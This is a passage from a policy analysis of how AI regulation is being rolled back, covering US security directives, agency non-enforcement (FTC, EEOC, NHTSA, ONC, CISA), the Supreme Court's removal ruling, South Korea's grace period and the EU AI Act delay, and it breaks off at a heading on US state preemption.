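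Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead reads the memorandum as one of two June directives that signaled a more cautious approach. Parts of NSPM-11 support this reading. It requires national security agencies to use reliable and controllable AI, and it orders standard methods for testing it. But these provisions mainly protect the military from AI failures, while the old prohibitions also protected people from harm by AI that worked as intended.

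The Pentagon's capacity for independent testing had already shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46. The office checks whether weapons and other systems work under realistic conditions. Hegseth said the change would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. Congress created the office by statute in 1983, so its legal duties remained, but it had half the staff to carry them out as the military was adopting more AI.

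Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy went further by setting up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any internal requirement not imposed by statute. The strategy listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles, and set a goal of giving the military new AI models within 30 days of their public release. A faster process could help soldiers who now work with outdated software. However, a testing requirement offers little protection if officials can waive it whenever it causes delay.

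### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also called for AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. NSPM-11 later made the government's position general policy. It directs national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including the policy that no company may have the power to block the use of an AI system the military depends on. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), sees this as a threat to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

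The government has a fair argument that elected officials, not a company, should decide how the military operates. A contract is also a weak substitute for a public rule, since the company can negotiate away its conditions and the people those conditions protect cannot enforce them. But the argument for leaving these decisions to elected officials is strongest when the government has its own public rules, and the administration rescinded the most specific ones in June 2026.

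Courts have split over the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

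## Keeping the law but enforcing it less

A government can keep a law in force but do less to explain it, detect breaches or act on them. Such non-enforcement matters a great deal for commercial AI in the United States, because most of the federal laws that apply to it are older, general statutes against deception, discrimination and unsafe products.

An agency can withdraw its guidance on how a law applies to AI, or release a company from a past settlement. It can require less reporting from companies, and so learn of fewer problems. This sometimes takes a formal rule change, which comes close to repeal, but the statute behind the reporting stays in force. An agency can also abandon a legal theory, meaning a recognized way of proving that someone broke the law, or lose the staff who enforced the law.

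### Why non-enforcement is hard to see and to challenge

Reduced enforcement is harder to see than repeal, because repeals are published in the *Federal Register* and an investigation that nobody opened leaves no public record. Outsiders often can't tell whether a regulator is working quietly or doing nothing. For example, Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, is running a pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, officials sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials, but did not announce the demands. The public found out because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

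Courts seldom make an agency enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from using drugs for executions, a purpose it had never approved. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce. The Court reasoned that an agency has to weigh its budget, priorities and chances of winning, and that judges are poorly placed to second-guess those decisions. The presumption can be overcome if a statute tells the agency when to act, and the Court left open whether the presumption applies to a policy so extreme that the agency has abdicated its duties. A challenger must also show a personal legal injury, which is difficult when the complaint is that the government did not act against someone else.

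In *State Farm*, the car safety agency NHTSA could not rescind its seatbelt rule without good reasons, but it probably would not have had to explain to a judge why it declined to pursue individual carmakers that ignored the rule. Some of this freedom is unavoidable, since no agency can pursue every violation and a new administration is entitled to its own priorities. It is harder to justify when officials use it to stop bringing a whole category of cases that Congress provided for.

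### The Rytr settlement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2024 it accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, of breaking that law with a feature for writing customer reviews. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and the FTC alleged that the feature's likely only use was to produce fake ones, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled, and the final order, which the commission approved that December, banned it from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials.

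Two Republican commissioners dissented from the FTC's Rytr order, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman under Trump. After the AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review its past orders, the commission set aside the Rytr order on December 22, 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the FTC's first action to implement the plan.

In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC concluded that Rytr had not broken the law. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive. The commission wrote that it and the courts had accepted this theory in at least three situations: supplying deceptive marketing material, selling something inherently deceptive, and knowing or having reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. It found that the facts alleged against Rytr fitted none of these and supported no other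 version of the theory. In its 2024 complaint, the commission had not alleged that Rytr knew its customers were publishing false reviews, and had not identified any such review. It had also conceded that the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. Ferguson had argued in dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors.

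The legal criticism is strong, but the pencil comparison is weak because a pencil maker does not offer a special product for writing testimonials. The finding that the order "unduly burdens AI innovation" is less well supported. The commission reasoned that an order correcting no violation has no benefit, so any burden is undue. It gave no estimate of what the ban had cost Rytr or anyone else, and it did not consider a narrower order, such as one barring Rytr from serving customers it had reason to believe were posting fake testimonials.

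Normally the FTC must explain a proposed change to the company and give it 30 days to respond. Rytr waived that right and agreed to the change, so no party had a reason to appeal. The FTC said it would still pursue companies that use AI to deceive people, and the statute is unchanged. But a firm selling a similar tool now has much less reason to ask what its customers do with it.

### Guidance on hiring software

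The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against discrimination at work. Within days of Trump's return to office in January 2025, the agency removed its AI guidance from its website. A 2022 document had explained how hiring software could unlawfully screen out people with disabilities, and one from 2023 had covered software that produces unequal results by race or sex.

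The 2023 document applied a rule of thumb that federal agencies had adopted in 1978. If one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's, the difference may be a sign of discrimination. Suppose a screening tool passes 60% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the employer should investigate whether the tool measures something the job needs. The document also warned employers that they could be responsible for a tool even if a vendor had designed it.

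The EEOC gave no detailed public explanation for removing the guidance. The best argument for removing it is that it had no legal force and had not gone through public consultation, and that the law applies to software as it does to any other hiring method. The removal therefore did not relieve employers of any duty. An employer who trusts a vendor's assurances can still lose in court, and now has less warning of that risk. Large companies can pay lawyers for the same advice, so the removal mainly hurts small employers and applicants trying to work out whether they have a claim.

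### Abandoning disparate impact

Disparate impact is liability for a practice that disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended the disadvantage. The Supreme Court recognized it in employment law in 1971, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. An employer can defend a practice by showing that the job requires it.

The theory matters for AI because software has no intentions to prove and often produces unequal results indirectly. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported a well-known example in 2019, which the California Department of Justice (2026) cited in a letter to federal health officials. Hospitals and insurers chose patients for extra care using an algorithm that measured medical need by past health costs. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated how sick they were. A lawsuit over such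 a tool would probably fail if it had to prove intent.

On April 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and to review their pending cases. According to the order, this liability makes employers presume that any difference in outcomes is unlawful, which pushes them to consider race to balance their workforces. That is a real risk if employers treat the four-fifths rule as a quota. But the law already lets them keep a practice that the job requires, and they can often fix a bad tool by choosing a better measure, as the hospitals could have done by predicting illness instead of cost.

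The order could not repeal the 1991 statute, so its effect depended on what agencies did next. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC had told its staff to close pending charges based on disparate impact by the end of the month. Workers could still sue on their own, but an applicant rarely has the data to show how a tool treated thousands of other people, while the EEOC can demand that data. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on credit discrimination.

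The Justice Department went further in December 2025 with a final rule, issued without prior public comment, that removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI bans race discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, including many police forces. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that only the government, not private individuals, can enforce the disparate impact rules under Title VI, so victims cannot sue under them now that the department has dropped them for the organizations it funds. State attorneys general may have their own laws to use.

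### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that happen while automated driving technology is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. The requirement covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed at the same time but requires the driver to stay attentive.

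Early in Trump's second term, some people expected NHTSA to repeal the crash-reporting duty, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Instead, the agency amended it in April 2025, effective that June. The comparison below draws on NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) and its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a 2026 filing that explains the changes.

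| Subject | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after a death, a hospital trip or a crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist | One day, with an update within ten | Five days |
| Driver assistance crash in which the only trigger is that a vehicle needed towing | Report | No report |
| Minor crash of an automated driving system | Report every one | Report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something |
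| Month without a crash | Confirm that there is nothing to report | No report |
| Several companies involved in one crash | Each reports | Usually one reports |
| Estimated work for all companies | 31,319 hours a year | 19,208 hours a year |

FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel, as saying the policy would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process". The agency has a convincing case for most of the changes. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends, even though NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Duplicate reports sometimes confused investigators, who also learned little from a monthly form confirming that nothing had happened. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a serious crash, though they did so by choice and could stop.

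Only part of the 39% fall in estimated hours came from relaxing the rules. Eliminating whole categories of paperwork saved 5,639 hours, less than half of the reduction. The rest came from a mix of lighter duties, companies' growing experience and better estimates. The remaining burden is modest. NHTSA estimates the labor cost at about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 for each of the 110 companies it expects to be covered. A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

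The change with the clearest drawback is that carmakers no longer have to report driver assistance crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed. Millions of cars have these systems, and a pattern of minor crashes can reveal a defect before it kills anyone. The data were already incomplete because some carmakers hear about a crash only if the owner contacts them, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains. Dropping these reports is a rollback because the agency now has less information, while the longer deadline and the end of duplicate reports are closer to ordinary revision.

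When NHTSA asked for comments in 2026 on whether to keep collecting the reports, it received 14. Most expressly supported an extension, and the agency kept the new version unchanged. The reporting requirement runs for three years from April 2025, so it will lapse in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

### Model cards in health software

Hospitals use predictive software to flag patients who, for instance, may be developing sepsis or are likely to be readmitted. Many of these tools are built into electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies that software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* cites department figures showing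 that certified software supports the care provided by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, in a list known as a model card. The facts include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is meant for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and what its known risks are. Developers also have to manage those risks. In December 2025, ONC proposed ending both requirements.

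ONC published its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), in October 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed 14, but it still dropped the model card requirement. Both AI requirements end on December 28, 2026.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. It had also complained in its proposal that other technology companies selling to hospitals had no such duty. This complaint is fair, because a developer of certified records had to disclose more than a competitor selling a separate AI tool, and ONC's certification program alone could not correct the imbalance.

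The claim that nobody used the cards is weaker. ONC wrote in the proposal that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed any fact on a card. The requirement was then less than a year old, and ONC could have asked hospitals. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the people who actually read the cards were the hospital staff who buy and monitor software. A committee choosing a hospital's sepsis alert, for example, has time to study training data that a nurse on a night shift doesn't.

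The office of California's attorney general began questioning hospitals about their algorithms in 2022. Many reported that they relied on vendors' assurances that a tool was unbiased and had little insight into how it worked. The attorney general's letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. Neither the inquiry nor the survey shows that the cards worked, because the inquiry began before they existed and people who call transparency important may still not read a model card. But the attorney general reasonably concluded that ONC should revise cards that users found unhelpful before abandoning them.

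The savings do not settle the matter either. ONC expects the entire rule to save $1.55 billion over time, equivalent to about $108 million a year, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. That total includes the 14 abolished criteria and six other revisions, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

The duplication argument is weaker because the other protections don't cover the same ground. Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, as Nonalgorithmic points out. The remaining protection for those tools is the discrimination rule, but the president has told agencies to give low priority to unintended discrimination. Hospitals can require the 31 facts in their purchase contracts, but a small rural hospital has less power to insist on them than a large chain.

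ONC had to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. Anyone with standing can challenge those reasons in court under *State Farm*. The procedure probably helped keep 20 of the criteria that ONC wanted to remove. Nobody had a comparable opportunity to defend the EEOC's guidance.

### Staff cuts at CISA

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, helps hospitals, utilities and civilian agencies defend their networks. By June 2026 the Trump administration had cut CISA's workforce by a third and pushed out almost every senior career official, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) by the Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the administration. CISA had also lacked a Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office, and the White House had proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million.

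The White House has defended cuts at CISA by arguing that the agency had strayed into policing online speech and duplicated other programs. But work on misinformation was a small part of what CISA did, so ending it would not explain the loss of a third of the staff.

CISA mostly advises and warns, so the cuts reduced information and practical help more than penalties. They also came just before CISA had to help design the classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. If that test shows that a model can break into a hospital's network, the hospital will need someone to tell it what to repair. The National Security Agency can do much of the testing, but it has far less experience helping hospitals and water companies.

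Staff cuts are harder to reverse than other forms of non-enforcement. A new agency chair can republish guidance quickly, but replacing experienced specialists takes years, especially when AI companies pay much more. The effects of staff cuts are also hard to prove, because an agency that misses a problem might have missed it with a full staff.

### The end of independent commissions

Congress designed the FTC so that presidents could not easily control its enforcement choices. From 1914, a president could dismiss any of its five commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without alleging any of these. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that she was told only that her service was "inconsistent with [the Trump] Administration's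 priorities".

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the firing 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president. The FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases or sues. The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions probably lost their protection too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In a separate case the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the Fed's distinct history.

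A president can now dismiss a commissioner for bringing a case against an AI company or for refusing to drop one. A president who wanted tougher enforcement could use the same power. Supporters of this power can also argue that voters should be able to hold someone responsible for how an agency uses its discretion, and that they cannot vote out a commissioner.

The Rytr case shows how the change may deprive the public of informed criticism. In 2024 the FTC's Republican minority published detailed dissents, which gave the company's defenders an argument and later became the basis for setting the order aside. When the FTC set it aside in 2025, its only two members were both Republicans, as Broadband Breakfast reported, and nobody inside the commission wrote a dissent. When courts rarely review enforcement choices, a dissent may be the only informed criticism the public gets.

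The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote, before a commission acts. A quorum of three would have stopped two commissioners from setting aside the Rytr order. But it would also have stopped them from bringing new cases, so a president who wanted less enforcement could get it by leaving seats empty.

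### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, but the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. The act requires companies to tell users when a service relies on generative AI or on AI for sensitive purposes such as health care and lending, and to label some AI-generated material. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the models' risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

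The government wanted to give companies time to learn a new and fairly vague law, and it offered them advice in the meantime. That is a good reason, because fining a small company for misreading a rule that officials have barely explained may lead other companies to avoid AI or hire lawyers without making anything safer.

A grace period is good administration if the duty already applies, the end date is fixed, officials use the time to learn where companies are failing and help them comply, and the regulator can still act on serious harm. A grace period becomes non-enforcement when officials stop checking compliance, or extend the deadline each time companies say they are not ready.

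South Korea meets some of these conditions. The duties have applied since January, and the ministry in charge can still investigate exceptional cases, such as a death or a serious violation of human rights. It said it would otherwise hold back on both investigations and fines. Holding back on investigations is more worrying, because a fine of $20,000 hardly deters a large technology company, while an investigation can force it to reveal what went wrong and embarrass it in public. The grace period will also last "at least a year", which leaves its end date open. The ministry could keep the benefits of the grace period if it waived fines but still investigated ordinary complaints and announced a final date.

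## Delaying and narrowing the EU AI Act

Unlike South Korea, which let its AI duties begin on time but delayed the fines, the European Union postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for hiring, credit, education and other listed uses. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which made this change, entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules were due to apply. It also loosened several other duties, added two bans and strengthened the Commission's AI Office.

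### How the high-risk rules work

The Act regulates high-risk AI roughly as the EU regulates toys and elevators, by placing most duties on the company that makes the system, called the provider. The provider must manage the system's risks, check its training data, document how it works, and make it accurate and secure. It must also design the system to keep records and allow human oversight.

The system must then undergo a conformity assessment before its first sale. For most listed uses, including hiring, the provider does this assessment itself, while some biometric systems and many regulated products need an outside assessor. Providers of systems for listed uses then register them in a mostly public EU database. Deployers, the organizations that use a system, must assign trained staff to oversee it. Breaching these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover,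 whichever is higher.

The Act's requirements are general. A hiring tool, for instance, needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and technical standards are supposed to explain how to measure and document it. Companies do not have to follow the standards, but authorities must presume that a system meeting them complies with the requirements.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes how these standards fell behind schedule. The Commission requested them from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, a year before lawmakers finished the Act. It updated the request to match the final text only in June 2025, and the two bodies missed their deadline of August 31 that year. Many national governments also missed an August 2025 deadline for appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules.

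### From proposal to law

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed to start the high-risk rules only after it had confirmed that standards or other support tools were ready. The rules would apply to listed uses six months after that confirmation and to regulated products 12 months after it. Even without that confirmation, the rules would apply to listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to regulated products from August 2, 2028.

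Parliament and the Council settled their positions in March 2026. Observers expected a deal in late April, but the two sides were still arguing about products covered by other safety laws, according to the legal news site Mondaq. They reached a political agreement on May 7. Parliament adopted the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of the negotiations, traces the main changes to their origins.

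| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for listed uses (originally August 2, 2026) | Six months after standards are ready, or December 2, 2027, at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally August 2, 2027) | 12 months after standards are ready, or August 2, 2028, at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
| AI literacy | No duty on companies | A weaker duty on companies |
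| Registration of systems that providers consider exempt | Abolished | Kept, with less information |
| Use of sensitive personal data to correct bias | Allowed if necessary | Allowed if strictly necessary |
| Marking of AI-generated content by existing systems | By February 2, 2027 | By December 2, 2026 |
| Sexual images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Banned from December 2, 2026 |
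| AI in machinery | Stays under the Act's high-risk rules | Moves to the machinery law |

Parliament and the Council both refused to let the rules' start date depend on a decision by the Commission. Instead, they fixed the dates at the latest ones the proposal allowed. This gave companies certainty but denied the public an earlier start if the standards were ready sooner. The technology industry group CCIA Europe had asked for exactly these dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by Parliament's research service.

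### Literacy, registration and smaller firms

The Commission wanted to abolish companies' AI literacy duty and have governments encourage training instead. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected, recommending that any new duty on governments add to the companies' duty rather than replace it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The compromise kept a weaker duty on companies and specified that they need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy.

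The Commission was right that the old duty was unclear. Nobody had defined "sufficient" literacy, and more than half of the companies that answered its survey reported extra costs because they did not know what the law required. Publishing a definition might have solved that. The Commission also argued that people who oversee high-risk systems would still need proper training, but the Omnibus postponed that requirement along with the other high-risk rules. Until December 2027, only the weaker duty covers a recruiter who uses AI to rank applicants.

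Registration matters most for systems exempted from the high-risk rules. A provider can decide that a system used in a listed area is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow task, such as sorting files. The database entry lets outsiders see that the provider has made this claim. The Commission proposed to abolish these entries and estimated that this would save at most 1,485 companies €100 a year each, or €148,500 in total.

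Parliament and the Council kept the entries, as civil society groups had urged, but removed two items from the form: a short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt, and the list of countries where it is available. The provider must still name the exemption it relies on, and national authorities can demand its full assessment. The cuts save very little, and they deprive the public of useful information, since a journalist can find out that a company claims an exemption but can no longer read its reasons.

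The Omnibus also extends some of the Act's relief for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these are larger firms with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. They can file simpler documentation, and their maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules is now the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, instead of the higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million. Fines for banned practices stay the same for these firms.

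The European consumer organization BEUC opposed this extension. A small company's hiring tool can rank as many applicants as a large company's, so the maker's size is a poor guide to the harm a tool can do. The Commission responds that smaller firms spend proportionally more on compliance and that the safety requirements do not change. This is a good reason to simplify forms but a weaker reason to lower fines, since the original Act already required authorities to make penalties proportionate.

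### Overlap with product law

AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk if it is a "safety component" and the product needs an outside assessment. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component. For example, software that only makes an elevator more efficient no longer counts unless its failure could endanger people. This seems reasonable because the dangerous cases are still covered, but providers are the first to judge whether a failure would be dangerous, and some will underestimate the danger.

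The larger dispute was over whether the AI Act or existing product safety laws should apply to AI in regulated products. Business groups complained that manufacturers would face overlapping duties under both. Parliament proposed moving all of these product laws out of the Act's full high-risk regime, which would have narrowed the Act much more than the Commission had suggested. The final text does this only for machinery.

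For other products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission has until August 2, 2027, to decide where to use its new power to limit the Act's requirements. Parliament or the Council can block its decision within three months. The Act already let manufacturers combine their risk management and quality procedures, so the benefit of limiting the requirements will depend on how much duplication the Commission finds.

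### New bans and a stronger AI Office

The two new bans came from Parliament and the Council. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it designed a system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such material. The bans apply to systems already on the market, and violations carry the Act's highest fines.

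The AI Office gained sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The legal text lets it inspect company premises, order access to systems and charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the company refuses to cooperate. The office must publish its decisions on violations. If a national authority asks it to act, it has four months to say whether it will, and it must explain a refusal, which American agencies seldom have to do.

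The case for centralizing this work is that few experts understand the largest models, and 27 governments would struggle to hire enough of them. eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* reports that the data protection bodies wanted clearer limits on the office's role, especially over AI used by EU institutions. Lawmakers left those systems under the data protection supervisor. The Commission estimated that its proposal required 53 full-time staff, 15 of them transferred from other work. The law calls for "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the annual budget.

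### Duties on general-purpose models

The Omnibus kept the main duties on developers of general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2025, these developers have had to document their models, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

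The office's power to enforce these duties began on schedule on August 2, 2026, as Cooley confirms. The office can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine its developer. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU kept mandatory oversight of frontier models, which the US government gave up. EU law requires an American developer that sells its most capable model in Europe to test it and report serious incidents, while federal review in the US is voluntary. The EU's rollback mostly affects more ordinary systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place.

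### Reasons for the delay

The main reason was practical. Without standards, a company might spend heavily on compliance and later learn that an authority interpreted "appropriate" accuracy differently. It would also have had trouble finding outside assessors, because governments had not finished appointing the bodies that approve them. In a Commission consultation, companies developing AI named the lack of standards and guidance as their main obstacle. Small firms in a separate survey were more worried about which rules applied to them (30%) than about access to standards and guidance (18%).

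The Commission is partly to blame for the delay. The Act required it to publish guidelines by February 2, 2026, on which systems count as high-risk, but the draft was still open for comment in June, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026). The Act also allowed the Commission to adopt its own technical specifications if the standards were late. Writing those specifications might have taken too long, but the Commission had known since August 2025 that the standards had missed their deadline.

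The data protection bodies warned that a delay could weaken people's rights while AI was changing quickly, and invited lawmakers to consider keeping the original timeline. Consumer groups and other nonprofits added that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Supporters of the delay could reply that rules would protect few people without standards or working authorities. This is a strong argument for postponing technical requirements, but it does not apply to simpler ones, since an employer needs no standard to tell applicants that it uses AI.

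The Commission also expected savings. In its European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), it put them at €297 million to €433 million, mostly from two changes:

- **AI literacy, €222.75 million.** The Commission assumed that the duty cost companies up to €1,000 each beyond the training they would have provided anyway, and multiplied this by 222,750 companies using AI. The €1,000 is a guess. The calculation also assumes that the duty disappears, whereas the final text keeps a weaker one.
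- **The delay, €68 million to €204 million a year.** The Commission took its earlier estimate of the yearly cost of the high-risk rules, €200 million to €600 million, and calculated that a lack of standards would add 34%. That figure comes from a survey with 44 responses, and the published percentages for this question fit only 15 or 30 answers. The average also appears to count the 40% who gave no figure as expecting no increase, so it may be too low.

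Neither calculation includes the costs of the changes for the people the rules were meant to protect. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, called the savings estimates for the wider digital package "overly simplistic and one-sided". The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no meaningful options to compare. But there evidently were such options, because Parliament and the Council then chose different ones on the start dates, literacy and registration.

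### A CV-screening tool sold in September 2026

On September 15, 2026, a hypothetical company with 60 employees starts selling a tool that ranks job applications. A private retailer buys it, and the tool ranks one applicant too low for an interview. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and because the tool profiles people, its maker cannot claim the exemption for narrow tasks. According to Bauer's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a recruiter who has no real power to overturn the ranking would not exempt the tool either.

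| Subject | Under the old dates | Under the new dates |
|---|---|---|
| Maker: risk management, data checks and documentation | Required before sale | Not required |
| Maker: conformity assessment | Self-assessment before sale | Not required |
| Maker: registration in the EU database | Required before sale | Not required |
| Retailer: trained person to oversee the tool | Required | Not required |
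| Retailer: telling applicants that it uses the tool | Required | Not required by the Act |
| Applicant: explanation of the tool's role in the decision | Available on request | Probably not available under the Act |
| Both companies: AI literacy | Ensure a sufficient level | Support its development |
| All of these high-risk duties after December 2, 2027 | Continue | Apply only if the tool's design changes significantly |

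The applicant's right to an explanation is uncertain. Lawmakers did not postpone the article that contains it, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and they did postpone the rules that define those systems. The exemption for systems sold before the new date makes a claim even less likely to succeed.

Other laws still protect the applicant. The retailer may not discriminate, and EU data protection law restricts significant decisions made entirely by software. But an applicant who does not know about the ranking has little reason to use these rights. The Commission has also withdrawn a proposed directive that would have made harm from AI easier to prove in court.

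If a city government had bought the tool instead, the high-risk duties would apply by August 2, 2030, even without a design change. The original Act set the same deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

### Whether postponement differs from repeal

For new systems, postponement is much less serious than repeal. The high-risk rules remain in the statute with fixed dates and will take effect without another vote. A company that plans to launch a hiring tool in 2028 has to prepare for them now. If lawmakers had repealed the rules, supporters would have needed a new majority to bring them back.

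Under the old dates, the tool sold in September 2026 would have had to comply with the high-risk rules from its first sale, but now it may never have to. A company that lawfully sells even one copy before December 2, 2027 can keep selling the same model afterward without meeting those rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

The original Act already exempted systems sold before August 2, 2026. The Omnibus extends the exemption to hiring, credit and education tools sold in the following 16 months. For AI in regulated products, the cutoff appears to have moved by two years, to August 2028.

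Lawmakers have a fair reason to exempt older products such as medical scanners already installed in hospitals. Redesigning them is expensive, and their makers could not have planned for rules that did not yet apply. The reason is weaker for online software, which a provider can update for every customer at once.

Frequent updates may also limit the exemption in practice. Replacing the model behind a hiring tool would probably count as a significant change, while fixing a minor bug would not. The line between these cases is unclear. The exemption creates a bad incentive, because a provider that discovers its tool is biased might avoid a thorough redesign that would bring the tool under the full rules.

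Lawmakers could have avoided much of this by starting the duties in August 2026 and suspending fines until the standards were ready, much as South Korea did. Companies would have objected that customers might refuse to buy systems that did not yet comply with the law. More narrowly, lawmakers could have postponed only the requirements that depend on standards. The maker of the hiring tool would then have had more time to prove the tool's accuracy, but the retailer would have had to tell applicants about the tool from the start.

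The new dates will also hold only as long as a majority supports them. The Omnibus calls for the Commission to have standards and guidance ready "in due time" but has no provision for what happens if they are late again. The Commission is reviewing all of the EU's digital rules and may propose further changes. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, companies can argue for another delay on the same grounds and cite this one as a precedent.

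## Overriding or repealing state AI laws in the United States

In the United States, states wrote many of the binding rules aimed specifically at commercial AI, so the federal government cannot simply amend them, the way the European Union could postpone the high-risk rules in its own AI Act. The federal government can instead override state laws (preemption) or press the states to change them. By late November 2026, Congress had not overridden any state AI law and the administration had not won a court ruling against one, but Colorado had repealed and replaced its own AI law, one of the broadest in the country.

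### How federal law displaces state law

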